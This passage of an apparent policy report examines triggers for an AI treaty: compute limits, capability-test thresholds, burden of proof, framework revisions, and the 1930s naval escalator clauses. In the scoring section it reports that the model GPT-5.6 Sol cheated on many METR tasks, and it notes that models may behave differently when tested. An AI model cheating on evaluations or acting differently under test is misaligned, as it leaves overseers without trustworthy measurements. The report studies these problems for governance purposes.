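### What the count leaves out

A count of training operations excludes the compute used for inference, which is running a trained model to produce answers. Current "reasoning" models improve their answers by using more compute on each one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that developers can reduce inference compute by about a factor of ten by using ten to a hundred times more compute in training. If the reverse is also possible, a developer could stay well under a training limit and make up the difference by using more compute whenever it ran the model.

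Barnett suggests that this might require monitoring inference as well. The problem would be smaller if dangerous amounts of inference needed large groups of chips, because inspectors would already be monitoring those. But MIRI's analysis of catch-up cites a paper in which language models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each, so even a large increase in cost might not deter an attacker.

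Post-training is any training a model receives after the first stage, pre-training, such as practice at solving problems. The MIRI draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on it, aimed mainly at models that existed before the agreement. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and people already have copies of many of them. A run of 10^23 FLOP uses only 1% of the compute of a 10^25 FLOP pre-training run, but a small run can have a large effect. Epoch AI lists estimates that a single post-training technique usually improved a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30. Companies publish little about how much compute they use for post-training, so the estimates of g mostly do not capture it.

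Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. The compute count for the smaller model doesn't include the teacher's training, so it would count as a small run under a treaty limit. The MIRI draft partly addresses this by restricting runs above 10^22 FLOP to methods on an approved list. Inspectors could refuse a run that relied on a forbidden way of generating data, but developers need no approval for runs below 10^22 FLOP.

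Developers might also spread one large run across many small groups of chips. Counting the run's compute would still work in principle, but no inspector would be there to do it. Barnett's suggested responses include limiting the memory of unmonitored groups and searching for suspicious data traffic between them.

### Keeping the number current

Two laws and two draft treaties each provide for changes to a compute threshold. The laws are the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, and California's SB 53, as signed in 2025. SB 53 sets transparency duties for developers of frontier models.

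| Text | Threshold in FLOP | Who can change it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25: presumption of high-impact capabilities | European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Whenever necessary |
| SB 53 | 10^26: definition of a frontier model | State legislature, after a recommendation | Recommendations due yearly, the first by 1 January 2027 |
| Miotti's draft | 10^21: regulation; 10^24: ban | An agency that the parties still have to create | Conference at least once a year |
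| MIRI draft | 10^22: monitoring; 10^23: post-training ban; 10^24: ban | Technical Body, subject to a veto by the United States or China | At any time |

The laws and the treaties use compute thresholds for different purposes. A law that singles out the most advanced models may need a higher threshold as the industry grows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that compute for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year and that these runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. A treaty meant to keep a given dangerous capability out of reach needs a lower threshold as algorithmic efficiency improves. If a clause says only that a body may "update" the threshold in light of progress, governments could cite the same progress to justify raising or lowering it. Negotiators should therefore state what the threshold is for.

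None of the four texts uses automatic indexing, in which the limit falls each year at a rate written into the agreement. Like the default in the sample clause, indexing prevents a government from keeping the limit unchanged by stalling. But the parties must choose the rate years ahead. If they assume a rate of 3 and the true rate is 16, the limit will be about 150 times too high after three years. If they make the opposite mistake, it will be about 150 times too low and will ban many harmless models, which gives members a reason to leave. An index would also have to lower the other thresholds. At a rate of 6, the threshold for the MIRI draft's ban would fall in about 31 months from 10^24 to 10^22, the level where the draft now begins monitoring.

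Indexing is probably most useful as a default that a technical body can correct. A modest rate would at least keep the limit moving while the parties argue about the correct rate.

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements. It sets no date for amendments and doesn't specify how much improvement would require one. Parliament and the Council have three months to object to an amendment, and either can extend that period by another three. If algorithmic efficiency grew 16-fold a year, it would double in three months and quadruple in six.

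The EU can tolerate some delay in updating its compute threshold because the law does not rely on the threshold alone. A developer can argue that its model does not belong in the category despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it, including after an alert from its scientific panel. A treaty with a single hard limit would have neither option. Its members might also refuse to give an outside body the powers that EU states have given the Commission.

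California requires its Department of Technology to assess each year whether the definition of a frontier model still fits, and to report its recommendations to the legislature. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. These are the two main reasons for counting compute. The schedule ensures regular review, but the legislature can ignore the advice and leave the threshold unchanged.

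Miotti's draft treaty acknowledges that its thresholds are "imperfect proxies" and that dangerous systems will need less compute over time. It defines "algorithmic improvement" as any advance that either reduces the compute, data, time or cost of developing advanced AI or improves its capabilities. The draft does not use this definition as a trigger, and its articles on revising the thresholds never mention the term. The definition would be useless as a trigger because it sets no minimum, so almost any good research paper would meet it. The article on yearly threshold reviews contains no voting rule, so much depends on the agency, which the parties only promise to negotiate.

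The MIRI draft gives its Technical Body better evidence than any of the published studies had. Developers must hand over the code, the data and a compute estimate for every run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and the body can test the resulting models. It could then measure directly how much capability a given amount of compute now produces, but only while the relevant models fall within that range. If algorithmic efficiency improved 16-fold a year, a capability that needed 10^25 FLOP at signing would need less than 10^22 after about two and a half years, which is below the range the body inspects.

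The Director-General's emergency power covers the compute limits, the size of chip groups that states must declare, and the boundaries of restricted research. The Director-General can use it when "inaction poses a security risk", a condition broad enough to include an unforeseen efficiency gain. This is by far the fastest of the four procedures, but after thirty days either founder can veto the change and restore the old limit. A veto would let a state whose laboratory has found a better method use it under the old limit after waiting only a month.

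The drafters could reverse that default, so that the emergency limit stays until the Executive Council agrees to lift it. But then a false alarm could leave a state under an unnecessarily strict limit for as long as its rival liked, and both founders would have a strong motive to appoint a Director-General who never used the power. As a compromise, the emergency limit could last long enough for the Technical Body to test the new method, perhaps six months instead of one. The present clause also leaves open whether the Director-General could issue the same change again on the thirty-first day.

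## Capability evaluation results as triggers

If a trigger is based on a capability test, governments don't have to argue about efficiency, but they still have to agree on the test. Somebody has to choose the tasks, elicit the model's best performance, score its attempts, compare the score with a threshold, and issue a finding with legal effect. A government that dislikes the finding can dispute any of these steps, and it would have had reasonable grounds to do so in some prominent tests of 2026.

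### If-then commitments

AI companies already attach consequences to test results. They promise that if a model has a certain capability, they will delay deployment or further development until certain safeguards are in place. Holden Karnofsky (2024), who helped develop the idea in 2023, calls these promises if-then commitments in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment. He calls the capability that triggers such a commitment a tripwire.

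His main example is a model that could guide a malicious person through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. He suggests imagining someone with a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. The developer may then deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

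This format suits a treaty because the parties don't have to agree on when the danger will arrive. As Karnofsky explains, people who expect the capability soon can support the commitment because they expect it to bring safeguards soon, while people who think the capability is remote expect to pay for little more than testing.

Nobody can test this tripwire directly, since the experiment would involve releasing a weapon. In the closest substitute, volunteers would attempt comparable laboratory tasks with harmless materials. A simpler test checks whether the model can answer novices' questions as well as a human expert. When Karnofsky wrote, the most common tests were simpler still, such as questions about biology and chemistry.

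Developers deliberately make these tests easier than the real task, so a model that fails one is unlikely to manage the task itself. A model that passes may still be harmless, but its developer can no longer use that test to show that it is.

### Frontier safety frameworks

In a frontier safety framework, a developer explains how it will identify and respond to severe risks from its most advanced models. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which describes if-then commitments as a key part of these frameworks.

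OpenAI's framework had two levels at that time. A "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and required safeguards and security controls. A "Critical" capability could open unprecedented new routes, and required OpenAI to halt further development until its protections met a specified standard. Google DeepMind set alert thresholds below its "critical capability levels" to give it some warning before a model reached those levels.

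*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites a 2025 count by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Of twelve companies' policies, nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development.

Most of the thresholds are also vague. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons identifies a real concern but is too imprecise to enforce consistently. A company can use such a phrase because it interprets its own policy, and some policies let the company relax its commitments if a less careful competitor pulls ahead. Two rival governments would interpret the phrase differently as soon as an obligation depended on it.

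### Choosing the tasks

The parties would first have to decide whether the cyberattack tasks in the sample clause represent an attack by a novice or an expert using the model. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises company thresholds for often leaving this open. A model that cannot get a novice into a well-defended network might still save an expert months of work, so this choice alone could determine whether the trigger is met.

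Even a well-chosen set of tasks measures only part of the risk. According to Jackson and colleagues, benchmark results are most useful for showing that a capability exists. They do not show how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow, which also depend on the attackers and their targets' defences. Test results are therefore a good trigger for a review, but should be used cautiously to trigger anything more drastic.

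The tasks may also be faulty. Epoch AI's June 2026 update of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of its problems. If correct answers to all 19 faulty problems among Tier 4's original 50 were marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored 62%. A treaty with an 80% threshold would then have had a trigger that no model could meet, and nobody would have known for almost a year.

Evaluations can also overstate a model's capability and cause a false alarm. If the tasks or their solutions have leaked into the model's training data, it may pass from memory and fail at new tasks.

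### Drawing out the best performance

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that presents the task to the model and carries information from one step to the next. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A treaty trigger set at 80% would have been met only with the second harness.

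According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness keeps only the notes the model selects to carry forward. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none.

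A trigger about danger should depend on what a model can do with the best software available, because a serious attacker would use it. A government that wanted to avoid the trigger would defend the Standard harness as the fairer basis for comparing developers. It would have a point about comparison, since TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with an older model's 7.8% from the other harness.

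The developer usually knows most about how to get the best performance from its model. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI objected that the official harness understated the performance of its GPT-5.6 Sol model. With OpenAI's own harness, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI gained from publishing this because a high score was good publicity. If high scores triggered restrictions under a treaty, a developer would have a reason to keep settings that raise scores to itself.

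Models may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

### Scoring the attempts

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is the time a human would need, not how long the model runs. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR used more than a hundred coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

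METR (2026) reported in June that Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the attempts in which it cheated. According to R&D World, the horizon was 11.3 hours under METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success, and 71 hours if those attempts were discarded. The 71-hour figure had a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours because discarding the attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

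If a treaty had set its threshold at 24 hours, each government could have picked the scoring rule that suited it.

| Case | Disputed choice | Result | Treaty threshold | Trigger met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, time horizon | Cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 24 hours | No |
| | Testers discard cheating attempts | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | 24 hours | Yes on the central estimate, no on the lower end |
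| | Cheating counts as success | Over 270 hours | 24 hours | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | Standard harness | 62.7% | 80% | No |
| | Provider Adapter | 99.9% | 80% | Yes |
| Perfect model, original FrontierMath Tier 4 | 19 faulty problems reject right answers | 62% | 80% | No |

Each scoring rule has some justification. Exploiting a loophole doesn't show whether a model can do the task, and finding loopholes is itself a useful skill for a cyberattack. But if a treaty counts cheating as failure, more cheating lowers a model's measured horizon, so a developer could benefit from leaving the cheating uncorrected.

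The 24-hour threshold would have been a poor choice under any scoring rule, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Before writing a threshold into a treaty, drafters should make sure that a test can measure it.

### Setting the threshold

Many company thresholds compare a new model with existing AI systems instead of with what people can do without AI. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* warns that this can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. Suppose a trigger requires a score 20 points above that of the best existing model. Four successive models could each improve on the previous one by 15 points, raising the best score by 60 points, without activating the trigger. A fixed baseline, such as the performance of human teams without AI on the date of signature,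 avoids this problem.

A fixed baseline still leaves open how sure the parties must be that a model has crossed the threshold.

### "Cannot rule out" and the burden of proof

In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models although they had not found the models to be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that the developers' tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Such uncertainty is to be expected when tests are easier than the real task.

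On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September it named Astra its first model at that level and said that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Two days later, OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations.

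A treaty trigger worded "has reached the Critical level" would have been met on 1 September, giving other governments two days before the release. A trigger worded "cannot rule out" would have given them 27 days. Either way, they would have relied on OpenAI's own assessment, because the company was applying its own framework.

Under the first wording, whoever claims that the trigger is met has to show that the model is dangerous, whereas under the second the developer has to show that it is not.

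An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference between an ordinary and a reversed burden of proof. Suppose that a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A dangerous model would pass the test 95% of the time, and a harmless one 30% of the time because the test is fairly easy. The trigger is met under the ordinary burden if the model is more likely than not to be dangerous. Under the reversed burden, it is met unless the developer can bring the probability below 5%.

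| Evidence | Chance that the model is dangerous | Ordinary burden | Reversed burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 10% | Not met | Met |
| Model fails the test | 0.8% | Not met | Not met |
| Model passes the test | 26% | Not met | Met |

With the ordinary burden of proof, no result from this test could meet the trigger. A developer would also have no reason to allow a more demanding test, which could only make its position worse. With the reversed burden, a developer that refuses to test is treated like one whose model has passed, so it has good reason to cooperate. The United States government did something similar when it asked OpenAI to limit the preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while it assessed the model's capabilities (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*).

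The disadvantage is that about three quarters of the models that pass would be harmless. The clause also has to state how much doubt it allows. Karnofsky thinks it will probably never be possible to rule out a tripwire capability completely, so a trigger worded only as "cannot rule out" would always be met.

Whether to reverse the burden of proof should depend on what the trigger allows. Reversing it makes sense for a trigger that opens a review or adds temporary safeguards. It would be dangerous for a trigger that frees a party from its obligations, because a government that wanted to leave could nearly always say that it cannot rule out a secret breakthrough elsewhere. A party seeking release should therefore have to prove its case.

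### Capability red lines

Some proposals attach a much stronger response to a capability finding. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response by developers or governments if an AI system crosses it.

National laws offer few models for capability triggers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer. Prohibitions there cover what someone does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Prohibitions on use can be enforced only after someone misuses the system, whereas a capability trigger is meant to work before that.

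Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to interviews about AI systems that automate AI research, and spoke to 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other businesses and non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea, but almost all favoured measures to increase transparency.

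The main objection to red lines was that precise ones measure the wrong thing and broad ones are hard to apply. One forecaster said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it relates to the underlying danger. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance, or thought that crossing a line drawn now might turn out to be harmless. A former frontier-company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

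The sample was small and not random, so it is weak evidence of how many researchers hold each view. The interviews also took place a year before Astra's release, and some opinions may have changed since. The reasons the interviewees gave are more useful than the number on each side. Most of these reasons apply to a severe, automatic response, and they are much weaker against a trigger that only requires developers to report a result and governments to meet.

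In the interviews, 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. A trigger that applied only to released models could miss the most important ones, so drafters should also cover models used internally.

### When the threshold itself changes

A trigger can also lose its force if someone rewrites it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every available version of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions. Zhu then checked whether readers would learn what had changed from the company's own explanation.

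Companies had published explanations for eight of the twelve pairs, and those eight contained 392 material changes. The explanations failed to identify 64% of these changes on a strict reading, and 30% on a lenient reading that gives credit for mentioning the general type of commitment. Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. On the strict reading, companies failed to identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

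Revisions have repeatedly removed numbers from capability thresholds. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research originally referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The later version refers only to "historical rates", although the announcement described the capability levels as sharpened. An outsider could have tried to calculate whether a model had met the earlier threshold, but the later version gives no figure to use.

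Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models to help classify the changes, and no other person classified them independently. The models often disagreed about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change, so the 64% figure is rough. Using a different model for the classification changed the main figures by only a few points, which makes the overall pattern more credible. The study does not show that companies meant to hide anything.

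States could not quietly rewrite a treaty in this way, but a technical body could move the threshold without changing the treaty's text by altering a test's tasks, harness or scoring rule. Zhu's proposed remedy for companies would work here too. The body would have to list every material change and say whether it makes the trigger easier or harder to meet.

### Drafting remedies

The parties should agree on the test protocol before they have a result to dispute. The protocol would specify the tasks, the model version, the harness, the budget per attempt, and how to treat cheating. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes standard attacker profiles and fixed limits on attacker resources for tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It cites a review in which no company's model report met a common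 set of reporting criteria for chemical and biological risks. Governments therefore could not simply compare the reports companies publish now.

The evidence should include a record of how the test was conducted. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends stating who ran it, what access they had, how they managed conflicts of interest, and what outsiders can inspect. METR's report on Sol shows why these details matter. METR had access to the model's raw reasoning and to a "railfree" version, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication.

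Several tests are safer than one, provided the treaty specifies how to combine them. Suppose each of three tests gives a false alarm 10% of the time and misses a real danger 30% of the time, and that their errors are independent. If any one test is enough to activate the trigger, false alarms rise to 27% and missed dangers fall to 3%. If two must agree, false alarms fall to 3% and missed dangers to 22%. In practice the errors would be related, since one faulty test harness could lower all three scores. Separate tests for separate dangers are also useful. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that a system could qualify for an audit by crossing any of several thresholds, some for general capability and others for specific risks.

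A score should also come with a range. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave a time horizon between 75 and 350 minutes, with a central estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes. A treaty can use the two ends of such a range for different purposes, as in this revision of the sample clause:

The panel runs each test with the agreed harness and any others the parties supply, and uses the highest score. If a model breaks the rules of a task, the panel closes the loophole and runs the task again. If the upper end of the 95% range for the share of tasks the model completes reaches half, the panel warns all parties and repeats the test on a larger set within 30 days. If the lower end reaches half, any party has 60 days to call a conference to revise the limit.

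With 40 tasks and a standard formula for the range (the Wilson interval), a model that completed 13 or fewer would cause no warning, 14 to 26 would bring a warning and a second test, and 27 or more would meet the trigger. With 400 tasks, the warning zone would be proportionally narrower, from 181 to 219. The warning works like a "cannot rule out" finding with a stated amount of doubt, while the full trigger requires positive proof. Applied to time horizons with a threshold of 24 hours, the same rule would have produced no warning for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but it would have produced one for Sol if METR had discarded the cheating attempts.

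The formula accounts only for chance in the choice of test tasks, not for a poor harness or for better tools that appear after the test. The parties could therefore set a warning level below the trigger, as Google DeepMind does with its alert thresholds. If the best score rises by about 15 points between two rounds of testing, a warning level 15 points lower gives roughly one round's notice. The panel would also have to check that a harness supplied by a party does not contain the answers.

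Finally, the treaty needs a rule for replacing tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a metric that works today may not work as well in a year, and Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 left almost no room for a better model to score higher. The treaty could require the panel to prepare a successor as soon as any model passes 80%, and to run both tests on the same models for a time. The panel could then find the score on the new test that corresponds to the old threshold, much as Ho and colleagues placed models on a common scale. Until the parties accept the new test, a model that reaches the old threshold should still meet the trigger. Otherwise a government could disable the clause by refusing to approve a replacement.

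## A rival's breakthrough as a trigger

A panel can only test a model it has access to. If the model belongs to a rival that wants to keep it secret, other governments have to rely on intelligence reports, satellite pictures of data centres, and rumours. A government that already wants to train above the limit will find it convenient to conclude from these that a rival has done so. If it then suspends its own obligations, its neighbours have one more strong competitor to worry about, whether or not the report was true.

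Governments had the same difficulty with warships in the 1930s. Two naval treaties let their members exceed agreed limits in response to a state that had not accepted those limits. In 1938 Britain and the United States used such a clause against Japan without proof that Japan had done what they suspected.

### Rivals inside and outside the agreement

A member that secretly trains a forbidden model breaches the agreement. The others can demand an inspection, and treaty law generally lets the injured parties suspend their own obligations if the breach is serious enough. But a member that achieves a breakthrough within the limits, like the laboratory in the opening example, has not breached the agreement, and neither has a state that never joined. The members have no right to inspect that state, but the circumstances in which they accepted the limits have changed.

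| Who has the breakthrough | Breach? | Main evidence | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member, above the limits | Yes | Inspections, whistleblowers | Enforcement, then suspension by injured parties |
| A member, within the limits | No | Inspections, capability tests | Review of the limits |
| An outsider | No | Intelligence, public claims, refusals to answer | Limited escape, or tighter controls |

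Britain, France and the United States made this distinction in the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, signed in London in 1936. Article 26 let a party revise its building programme after a change of circumstances, but construction by another party within the limits did not count as such a change. Without that rule, any party could have used another's lawful battleship as an excuse to revise its own programme. An AI agreement needs a similar rule, though gains in algorithmic efficiency make it harder to apply, because a member's lawful model may show that the limit no longer works. That is a good reason to review the limit, but it should not free the other members from it.

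### The escalator clauses of 1930 and 1936

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines in the American, British and Japanese fleets. France and Italy did not accept these limits. Article 21, which became known as an escalator clause, therefore allowed a party to exceed its limits if it believed that new ships built by a state not bound by them materially affected its security. The party had to tell the others how much tonnage it would add, in which categories of ship, and why, but it did not need their consent. The others could then make a proportionate increase in the same categories.

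American officials disagreed about what "proportionate" meant. Navy Secretary Adams thought another party's extra light cruisers would entitle the United States to build extra heavy ones, while Admiral Pratt and Senator Reed thought they would not.

The 1936 treaty limited the size and guns of individual ships instead of the total tonnage of each fleet. It contained several clauses for events outside the parties' control.

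| Clause | Trigger | Who judges | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930, Art. 21 | New construction by a state outside the limits affects a party's security | The party claiming it | A stated increase, which the others could match in proportion |
| 1936, Art. 4(2) | A party to the 1922 Washington treaty has not agreed to a 14-inch gun limit by 1 April 1937 at the latest | Nobody needs to | The limit rises to 16 inches |
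| 1936, Art. 6(2) | Cruiser construction by any state affects a party's security | The party claiming it | Cruisers of up to 10,000 tons, for the other parties too |
| 1936, Art. 24 | A party is at war and its defence needs are affected | The party at war | Suspension of any or all obligations; others may follow |
| 1936, Art. 25 | An outsider authorises, builds or acquires a ship above the limits | Not stated | Departure from the limits on ships after three months |
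| 1936, Art. 26 | Any other change of circumstances affects a party's security | The party claiming it | Changes to that year's building programme after three months |

Article 26 had the vaguest trigger and gave the narrowest right. A party could invoke it on its own opinion, but only to change its building programme for the current year. It could exceed the 35,000-ton limit on battleships only after the more specific event described in Article 25. Drafters of an AI agreement could copy this arrangement by allowing a review based on a general fear about a rival, but requiring evidence of a particular forbidden model before anyone may train above the limit.

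The gun limit had the trigger that was easiest to verify. It depended only on whether Japan agreed to 14-inch guns by a certain date, so nobody had to find out what Japan was building. Japan declined on 27 March 1937, according to Hansard (1937), the record of British parliamentary debates, and the limit therefore became 16 inches.

### Japan declines to answer

Japan had not signed the 1936 treaty. In February 1938 Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden told Parliament of "persistent and cumulative reports" that Japan was building, or meant to build, ships above the treaty's limits (Hansard, 1938). The reports differed on the details. One member of Parliament asked about battleships of 43,000 tons, while Time magazine gave 46,000.

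On 5 February Britain, France and the United States asked Japan for assurances. The British note set a deadline of 20 February, according to the Manawatu Standard's *Text of Notes* (1938). Without a satisfactory reply, Britain would "be compelled to assume" that Japan had built, acquired or authorised ships above the limits.

Britain could not prove that Japan had a forbidden battleship, so Japan's refusal to disclose, which everyone could see, took the place of proof. The treaty did not provide for this. Article 25 required an actual or authorised vessel, and no clause stated what the parties could infer from a non-party's silence.

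Japan refused a week later. According to the Press Association's *Details Refused*, it saw no logic in assuming that a country withholding information must be building forbidden ships. It argued that a country with smaller forces than Britain and the United States could not safely reveal its plans, and offered to discuss limits on total fleet size instead.

The American Secretary of State doubted the legal basis. Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, wrote that there was no "completely convincing evidence" of a forbidden ship and that using Article 25 was "open to serious objection". He did believe, however, that Japan's refusal to provide information in itself affected American security. That argument fitted Article 26 better, which would not have released the United States from the limit on battleships.

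Johnson reports in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* that the French representative said his government had also been unable to establish with certainty that Japan was building such ships. At the same meeting, British officials said the Japanese ambassador had approached them to ask what assurances would make escalation unnecessary. The British had requested a statement that Japan had not built ships above the limits, was not building any and had no present intention of doing so. They also wanted maximum figures for tonnage and guns, and a warning before any change. Britain was willing to keep the figures unpublished and saw no objection to giving Japan similar information in return.

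Nothing came of this. The Press Association's *Naval Force* reported that by 1 April Britain and the United States had both invoked the clause, but that France would not do so unless another European power exceeded 35,000 tons. Britain explained that it had to regard the reports as substantially correct because Japan would not deny them.

They were right that Japan had exceeded the limit, but they underestimated by how much. Japan had begun building the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937. It displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns, so even the higher press estimate was far too low.

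### What a refusal proves

This success doesn't make the inference safe. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that an outsider is training a forbidden model, and suppose it would refuse to answer questions 95% of the time if it were. If an innocent state would refuse only 10% of the time, a refusal raises the probability of a forbidden model to about 90%. If an innocent state would refuse 80% of the time because it wants to hide how weak it is, a refusal raises the probability to only 54%.

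Members should therefore ask a question that an innocent state can answer without harming its interests. They could ask a state outside the agreement whether it has trained a model above the limit, and offer to have inspectors from a neutral country check the answer in confidence. An innocent state would have much more reason to refuse a demand for its training code and the locations of its data centres. But a state could still lie, or stay silent because it wanted the agreement to collapse.

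The "missile gap" shows how secrecy can conceal a rival's weakness. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, many American officials and politicians believed it had, or would soon have, far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, and outsiders could not easily check his claims. The US Air Force, which stood to gain from a larger missile programme, gave some of the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

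By September 1961, American satellites had photographed enough Soviet territory for a National Intelligence Estimate to put the Soviet force at only 10 to 25 launchers, and the true number was probably lower. If a treaty had then limited missiles and treated secrecy and alarming reports as proof of a Soviet lead, the United States could have escaped from it to catch up, even though the Soviet Union was behind.

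Satellites could settle the question because missile launch sites were large and fixed. They can also photograph data centres, but a photograph does not show what the chips inside are training. A false belief about a rival's AI model might therefore last longer.

### How one escape leads to another

Under Article 25, every party, not only the one that had asked to, could depart from the limits three months after the first notification unless the parties had agreed otherwise. During those three months, they were supposed to keep the departures as small as possible.

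According to *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State*, the French delegation feared in April 1938 that an escape without a new upper limit would encourage other continental navies to build more, and eventually affect smaller ships too. Britain had separate naval agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union and would have to announce its new plans to them. Its representatives preferred any reasonable ceiling, even a high one, to none. Secretary of State Hull had written in March that the United States did not want a ceiling.

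Japan could cite the escape as a reason to build. Japanese naval circles told the press that Japan would have to plan bigger ships if the others actually built above 35,000 tons. The United Press Association's *Britain's Reply* reported that Britain still hoped for a gesture from Tokyo but was planning two such ships by the end of May.

The three parties eventually agreed to limit escalation to 45,000 tons. The U.S. State Department's *Protocol signed June 30, 1938* lists the correspondence that led to this agreement, which lasted little more than a year. Britain suspended its obligations when it went to war with Germany in 1939. The United States was not at war, but Hull (1939), in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, also suspended all American obligations, citing the suspensions by several other parties. Article 24 allowed the American suspension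 if the parties consulted and could not agree on what each might suspend.

In a hypothetical AI agreement with five members, state A suspends the limit after a report about an outsider. B will follow if one other member has suspended, C if two have, D if three have, and E if four have. The suspensions then cascade through all five members, even if the report was false. But if B waits until two others have suspended, only A suspends the limit.

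The agreement can make B more willing to wait by allowing A only to match the outsider's estimated level, and by requiring A to keep admitting inspectors and to return to the limit on a fixed date. B then has less to fear from A. The 1930 rule of proportionate increases gave weaker protection because, although it limited the size of each response, it gave every party a reason to respond.

The MIRI draft does the opposite and tightens controls when an outsider makes progress. The MIRI Technical Governance Team acknowledges that governments with their own chips might abandon the agreement and race if they were not certain they could stop an outsider's project. To prevent this, members would deny outsiders advanced chips and adjust the compute limits as technology changed. They could also impose sanctions on a dangerous project, then disrupt it with cyber operations, and finally seize or disable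 its hardware.

Whether escape or tighter controls work better depends on what the parties fear. If they mainly fear domination by a rival, escape lets them catch up. If they fear superintelligence whoever builds it, as MIRI does, escape adds another dangerous project. But tighter controls only help if the members can stop the outsider, and they make mistaken intelligence more dangerous. A false alarm in 1938 would have led countries to build larger battleships than they needed, whereas one under MIRI's plan could lead to an attack on another country's data centre.

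### What AI companies promise about competitors

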